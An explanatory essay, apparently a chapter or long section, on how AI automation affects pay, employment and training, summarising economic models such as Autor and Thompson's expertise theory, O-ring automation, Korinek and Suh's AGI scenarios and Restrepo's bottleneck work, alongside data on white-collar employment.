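Growing demand protects jobs for as long as some of the work needs a person, as the demand formula for radiologists showed, but it doesn't hinder machines. Computation can strengthen the protection by making the work cheaper. The protection ends when customers want no more of the work. It also fails when the extra demand is for work that nobody would pay a person to do, as with most machine translation.

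People prefer a human to a machine for different reasons. Some expect the machine to do worse, like the students who thought a computer would overlook what was unique about them, and good results may change their minds. Chess fans want to see human effort, so they don't prefer to watch an engine just because it plays better. Only a change in custom or a large difference in price is likely to weaken a preference like theirs.

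### Which tasks the machine takes

When a machine matches experts on some of a job's tasks, the pay for that job depends on what the remaining tasks require. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two American occupations in which computers took over routine work.

| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Work that computers took over | Mostly simple bookkeeping | Mostly skilled work, such as computing prices |
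| Work that remained | Solving problems in the accounts | Counting, weighing and stocking |
| Jobs, 1980 to 2018 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | 0.54 million to 1.48 million |
| Typical hourly pay, after inflation | $13.07 to $18.17 | $14.30 to $12.43 |

After automation, fewer people could do what remained of the accounting clerk's job, and it paid 39% more. Almost anyone could do what remained of the inventory clerk's job, so the number of inventory clerks nearly tripled while their pay fell by 13%.

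Autor and Thompson assume that people with more expertise can do everything that people with less can do, and that everyone in an occupation has to do all of its remaining tasks. Automation therefore changes how many people qualify for the job. Automating the simple tasks raises pay and reduces employment, and automating the expert tasks does the opposite.

Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of the tasks in 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018. They judged how expert a task was by its vocabulary, treating rare words that belong to a particular field as a sign of specialized knowledge. In a shorter essay, *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), they report that pay rose by 18% when the required expertise rose by one standard deviation. Employment tended to fall as the required expertise rose, and to rise as it fell. They concede that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply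 because software made each clerk so productive that firms needed fewer. Their model rules this out by assuming that demand is elastic.

The same task can be a chore in one job and the expert part of another, as proofreading is for a professor and an editorial assistant. Autor and Thompson expect senior software engineers' pay to rise because AI takes over their routine code and leaves them the design. For junior engineers, writing code that worked was the expert task, so Autor and Thompson expect pay to fall and jobs possibly to increase as people with less technical skill enter the field. The Stanford payroll study found nearly the reverse among young workers in exposed occupations, whose employment fell while their pay hardly changed.

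Translation fits the theory better. Post-editing lowered rates and let less experienced people into the profession, but the number of jobs still fell slightly. Autor and Thompson also found that occupations tend to shrink when they lose tasks, expert or not. This effect can outweigh the arrival of new workers, which may explain the fall in jobs.

They predict that AI could lower doctors' pay by making diagnosis a less scarce skill, while nurse practitioners take on work that only doctors do now. That depends on licensing rules, which they expect doctors to defend. Early evidence on pay mildly supports the theory. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of job postings in 39 countries by Klein Teeselink and Carey, which found that pay rose slightly in jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch.

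Experiments within a single occupation have had mixed results on who gains most from AI. Benzell and Myers (2025) list ten in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*. AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger workers in seven, including trials with programmers and law students, and widened it in three, including one with investment analysts.

They also explain how the effect can reverse as AI improves. Suppose a job has two tasks, and a worker's output is the square root of the product of their skills at each. A senior with a skill of 4 at both produces 4, and a junior with a skill of 1 at both produces 1. An AI with a skill of 4 at one task helps only the junior, whose output rises to 2. An AI with a skill of 16 at that task raises the senior's output to 8 and the junior's to 4. The gap between them shrinks from 3 to 2 and then grows to 4, because the senior is still better at the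 task that AI can't do. A trial in which AI helps beginners most is therefore a poor guide to how the next model will affect that gap.

### When the remaining task gains value

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described production in which one bad step can ruin the whole product. He named his theory after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb apply the idea to the tasks within a job.

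Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains their model. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among $n$ tasks. The quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and output is the product of all the qualities. If the firm automates $k$ tasks, the worker can spend the freed time on the others. Let $q$ be the quality the worker used to achieve on each task and $\theta$ the quality the machine achieves. Output rises if

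$$\frac{\theta}{q} > \left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)^{(n-k)/k}$$

Suppose a lawyer has five such tasks and gives one to a machine. The lawyer can then spend 25% more time on each of the other four, which improves each by 25% and multiplies output by 1.25⁴, or about 2.44. Output therefore rises even if the machine does its task only 41% as well as the lawyer did. In this way, partial automation can raise a worker's value, and typically their pay.

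The 41% threshold depends on the generous assumption that quality rises in proportion to time. If 25% more time made each task only 5% better, the machine would have to be 82% as good as the lawyer. For work such as medical diagnosis, where an extra ten minutes may add little, the gain could be small.

Firms also have more reason to automate a job with few tasks. If a firm spends $10 million to automate one of twenty tasks, it still needs the worker for the other nineteen. If only one task is left, the same investment saves the whole wage. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, even though consultants rank higher on exposure indices.

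One of Imas's readers points out that this could make job losses very abrupt. Firms would put off automating a job with many tasks until machines developed elsewhere could do nearly all of them, then automate the rest at once. Until then, the workers would become more valuable and might reasonably feel safe.

People may lose even tasks they do better than AI. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model work as a sequence of steps, where a firm may leave a step to AI because AI already does the steps on either side. Suppose AI's version of a step causes ten minutes of corrections later, but passing the work to a person and back takes fifteen. The firm saves five minutes by leaving the person out. Consistent with this model, Demirer and colleagues find that AI is currently more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. The O-ring argument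 therefore probably applies better to a separate meeting with a client than to a step in the middle of preparing a document.

### If machines could do every task

Economists have also modelled what would happen to pay if AI could eventually do everything people can, a level of ability called artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) assume that all work consists of small, unchanging tasks, each of which takes a machine a certain amount of computation. Machines can do every task that takes less computation than a threshold, which rises exponentially, and only people can do the rest. The tasks complement one another, so plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another.

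In this model, pay depends on a race between automation and investment. Let $\Phi$ be the share of tasks that machines can do, $K$ the stock of machines and other capital, and $L$ the amount of labour. People earn more than the capital that could replace them only while

$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{\Phi}{1-\Phi}$$

Korinek and Suh start their simulations with machines able to do 61% of tasks ($\Phi$) and a capital-to-labor ratio ($K/L$) of 4.6, well above the required 1.6. But $K/L$ has to exceed 9 when machines can do 90% of tasks, and 99 when they can do 99%. If investment doesn't keep up, too many people compete for the remaining tasks, and pay collapses even before machines can do every task.

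In the long run, pay depends on whether there is a limit to how difficult human tasks can be. If the hardest task takes a finite amount of computation, machines will eventually be able to do it and pay will collapse. If tasks keep getting harder without limit, some work will always remain for people, and pay can rise forever as long as there are enough hard tasks.

| Scenario | Share of tasks only people can do | Pay |
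|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrinks by 1% a year but never reaches zero | Grows about as fast as output, which rises 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Reaches zero after 20 years | Rises slightly, then collapses before AGI arrives |
| AGI in 5 years | Reaches zero after 5 years | Collapses after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation | Falls sharply, then slowly | Collapses, then recovers from about year 9 |

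In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year, so society becomes very rich while pay collapses. Slower automation is not always better for workers. With the same settings and no limit on task difficulty, the model's equations imply that pay grows fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year and collapses only if that rate exceeds 18%.

Other assumptions can overturn these results. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, pay eventually collapses even though hard tasks never run out. But if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge, pay can keep growing even after machines can do every task.

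The brain's finite computing power is a good reason to expect a limit on how much computation mental tasks require. But automation may be limited by data instead, as in Farboodi and colleagues' model. People may then keep doing a task that would take little computation to automate if nobody has recorded enough examples of it.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that a finite amount of computation can do any kind of work, including physical work, and that the supply of computation grows without end. He separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Energy, food and science are possible bottlenecks. His examples of supplementary work include hospitality, literature and the work of judges. He proves that machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, possibly alongside people, and that some supplementary work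 may stay entirely human because automating it would waste computation.

In Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI, nobody can earn more than it would cost to replace them with computation. If the computation to do an hour of a lawyer's work costs $40, a lawyer can earn at most $40 an hour. Pay stops growing with the economy, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Yet Restrepo finds that total pay ends up at least as high as it was before AGI, though particular professions can still lose. He reasons that workers could always form a separate economy without AI and produce what they did before.

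How painful the change is depends on whether computation or good methods are scarce. If computation is scarce, firms automate gradually and pay adjusts smoothly. If computation is plentiful but good methods are scarce, each new method automates a kind of work all at once, and pay can drop suddenly.

Restrepo estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all computers together have the capacity of only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The long run he describes is therefore distant if replacing a worker takes as much computation as a brain performs, but many tasks take far less. Translation software uses a tiny fraction of that amount, so the cost of computation does little to support translators' pay.

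Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) reply to Restrepo in *Discussion*. They doubt that workers will gain from AGI. Restrepo compares an economy with AGI to one with no AI, but workers today start from partial automation, and moving from there to full automation could lower their pay. The owners of AI might also gain enough political power to change how society divides income. They add that computation can't replace athletes, because fans value human struggle.

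Thompson and colleagues also expect the high cost of computation to delay automation. They cite a study of visual tasks that machines could already do, which estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades even if costs halved every year. In October 2025 they also cited the best AI score of 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, as a sign that some abilities might need vastly more computation. But by November 2026, according to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%.

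### How fast organizations change

These models mostly ignore the time it takes a firm to change how it works. That time is central to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that AI may matter as much as the industrial revolution, but they distinguish between inventing a technology, building useful products with it, and the slow process in which people and organizations adapt.

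Electricity is the standard example. According to the economic historian Paul David, factories gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, after owners had rebuilt their factories around a small motor for each machine.

The opposing view is that AI will adapt to the workplace. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that AI would become a "drop-in remote worker" that a company could add to its staff like a new employee. It would read the company's old messages, learn its habits and use its existing software. The company would not have to reorganize its work, so adoption could be very fast. Mollick similarly suggests that AI could learn how a disorderly company works.

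So far the evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor. Programmers adopted AI faster than almost anyone, yet their coding activity rose far more than their software releases. Epoch AI set models to work like new employees, and none met its standard for staff. But navigating an organization is a skill, and models are getting better at it. If they become as good at it as a competent new employee, the history of electricity will be a poor guide to AI. Narayanan himself limits the argument to a future without a break in the pattern, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself.

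Cost is another reason for delay. Neil Thompson argues in an interview with Lorica (2026), *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*, that the fixed cost of putting AI to work favours large firms. Suppose a system costs $1 million to set up and saves $10,000 per worker each year. A firm with 500 workers recovers the cost in about ten weeks, while a firm with ten workers takes ten years. Small law firms and medical practices may therefore wait until they can buy a product that needs little setup.

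Adoption in the narrow sense has been quick. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) cites research finding that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. But a lawyer who asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter counts as a user, even if the firm still works as it did in 2019.

### White-collar jobs across the economy

Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026), a summary from February, reports that US employment in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services has been falling since late 2022, after growing steadily in the 2010s. These sectors account for over 40% of US GDP, and their output is still growing.

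In November, the institute and RAISE US estimated that white-collar employment was 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend, a shortfall equal to about 1% of all American jobs. According to Axios, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

Overhiring during the pandemic could explain a fall back to the trend, but not a fall 1.5 million below it, unless firms then cut too far. The trend is a weaker part of the estimate because it assumes that office employment would have kept growing as it did before interest rates rose in 2022. The decline also began when ChatGPT was only a few months old, too early for many firms to have replaced staff with it.

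AI has probably become a larger cause since then. A firm whose staff get more done can leave vacancies unfilled, which would reduce hiring without layoffs. But an employer worried about the economy does the same, and the two causes can't be told apart from the totals. The totals are also far from the most alarming forecasts. Chicago Booth Review quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. American unemployment was still low in February 2026.

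### Fewer places to learn

When firms stop hiring, they also stop training the people who would have become experts. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls this the "Missing Junior Loop" and warns of a coming shortage of people who can check machines' work.

Training can suffer even if no junior job disappears. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy in which beginners pick up tacit knowledge by working beside an expert and eventually become as skilled as the expert. Suppose there are six beginners and three experts, whose skills are 10, 6 and 4. If each project needs three beginners, all six work for the best two experts, and their average skill later is 8. If AI reduces the need to two beginners per project, the best two experts take on only four between them, and the other two beginners work for the third expert. All six still have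 jobs, but their average skill later is only 6.7.

The displaced beginners would pay to stay with the best expert, but they have no savings, they can't borrow against their future skill, and their pay can't fall below zero. They can offer only their labour, which AI has made less valuable. In Ide's model, AI may also have the opposite effect and lead the best experts to train more beginners than before, if it saves them enough time to run more projects. Ide thinks the early evidence points to displacement, but nobody has yet tracked where the affected graduates go. There are only anecdotes about some joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

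The loss depends on whether people can learn in some other way. Autor and Thompson point to medical residencies, legal clerkships and flight simulators, and expect institutions to create more training of this kind if experts remain valuable. Doctors are well placed because their training already has dedicated posts and rules. Translators and programmers have learned mostly through paid work. Many experienced translators in Quebec have become less willing to supervise trainees.

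People can also learn from machines. Professional Go players improved after AlphaGo, and Autor and Thompson cite a study in which an AI tool helped new customer service agents master the job sooner. But a Go program can evaluate any move immediately, while a junior lawyer learning when to tell a client to stop may wait years for feedback. A senior colleague can pass on lessons from cases that have already finished.

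A firm that cuts its junior posts saves money immediately but may not notice a shortage of senior staff for ten years. If AI can do the senior work by then, the firm will have lost little. If not, it will have to compete for a small number of experienced people, and higher pay won't quickly produce more of them.
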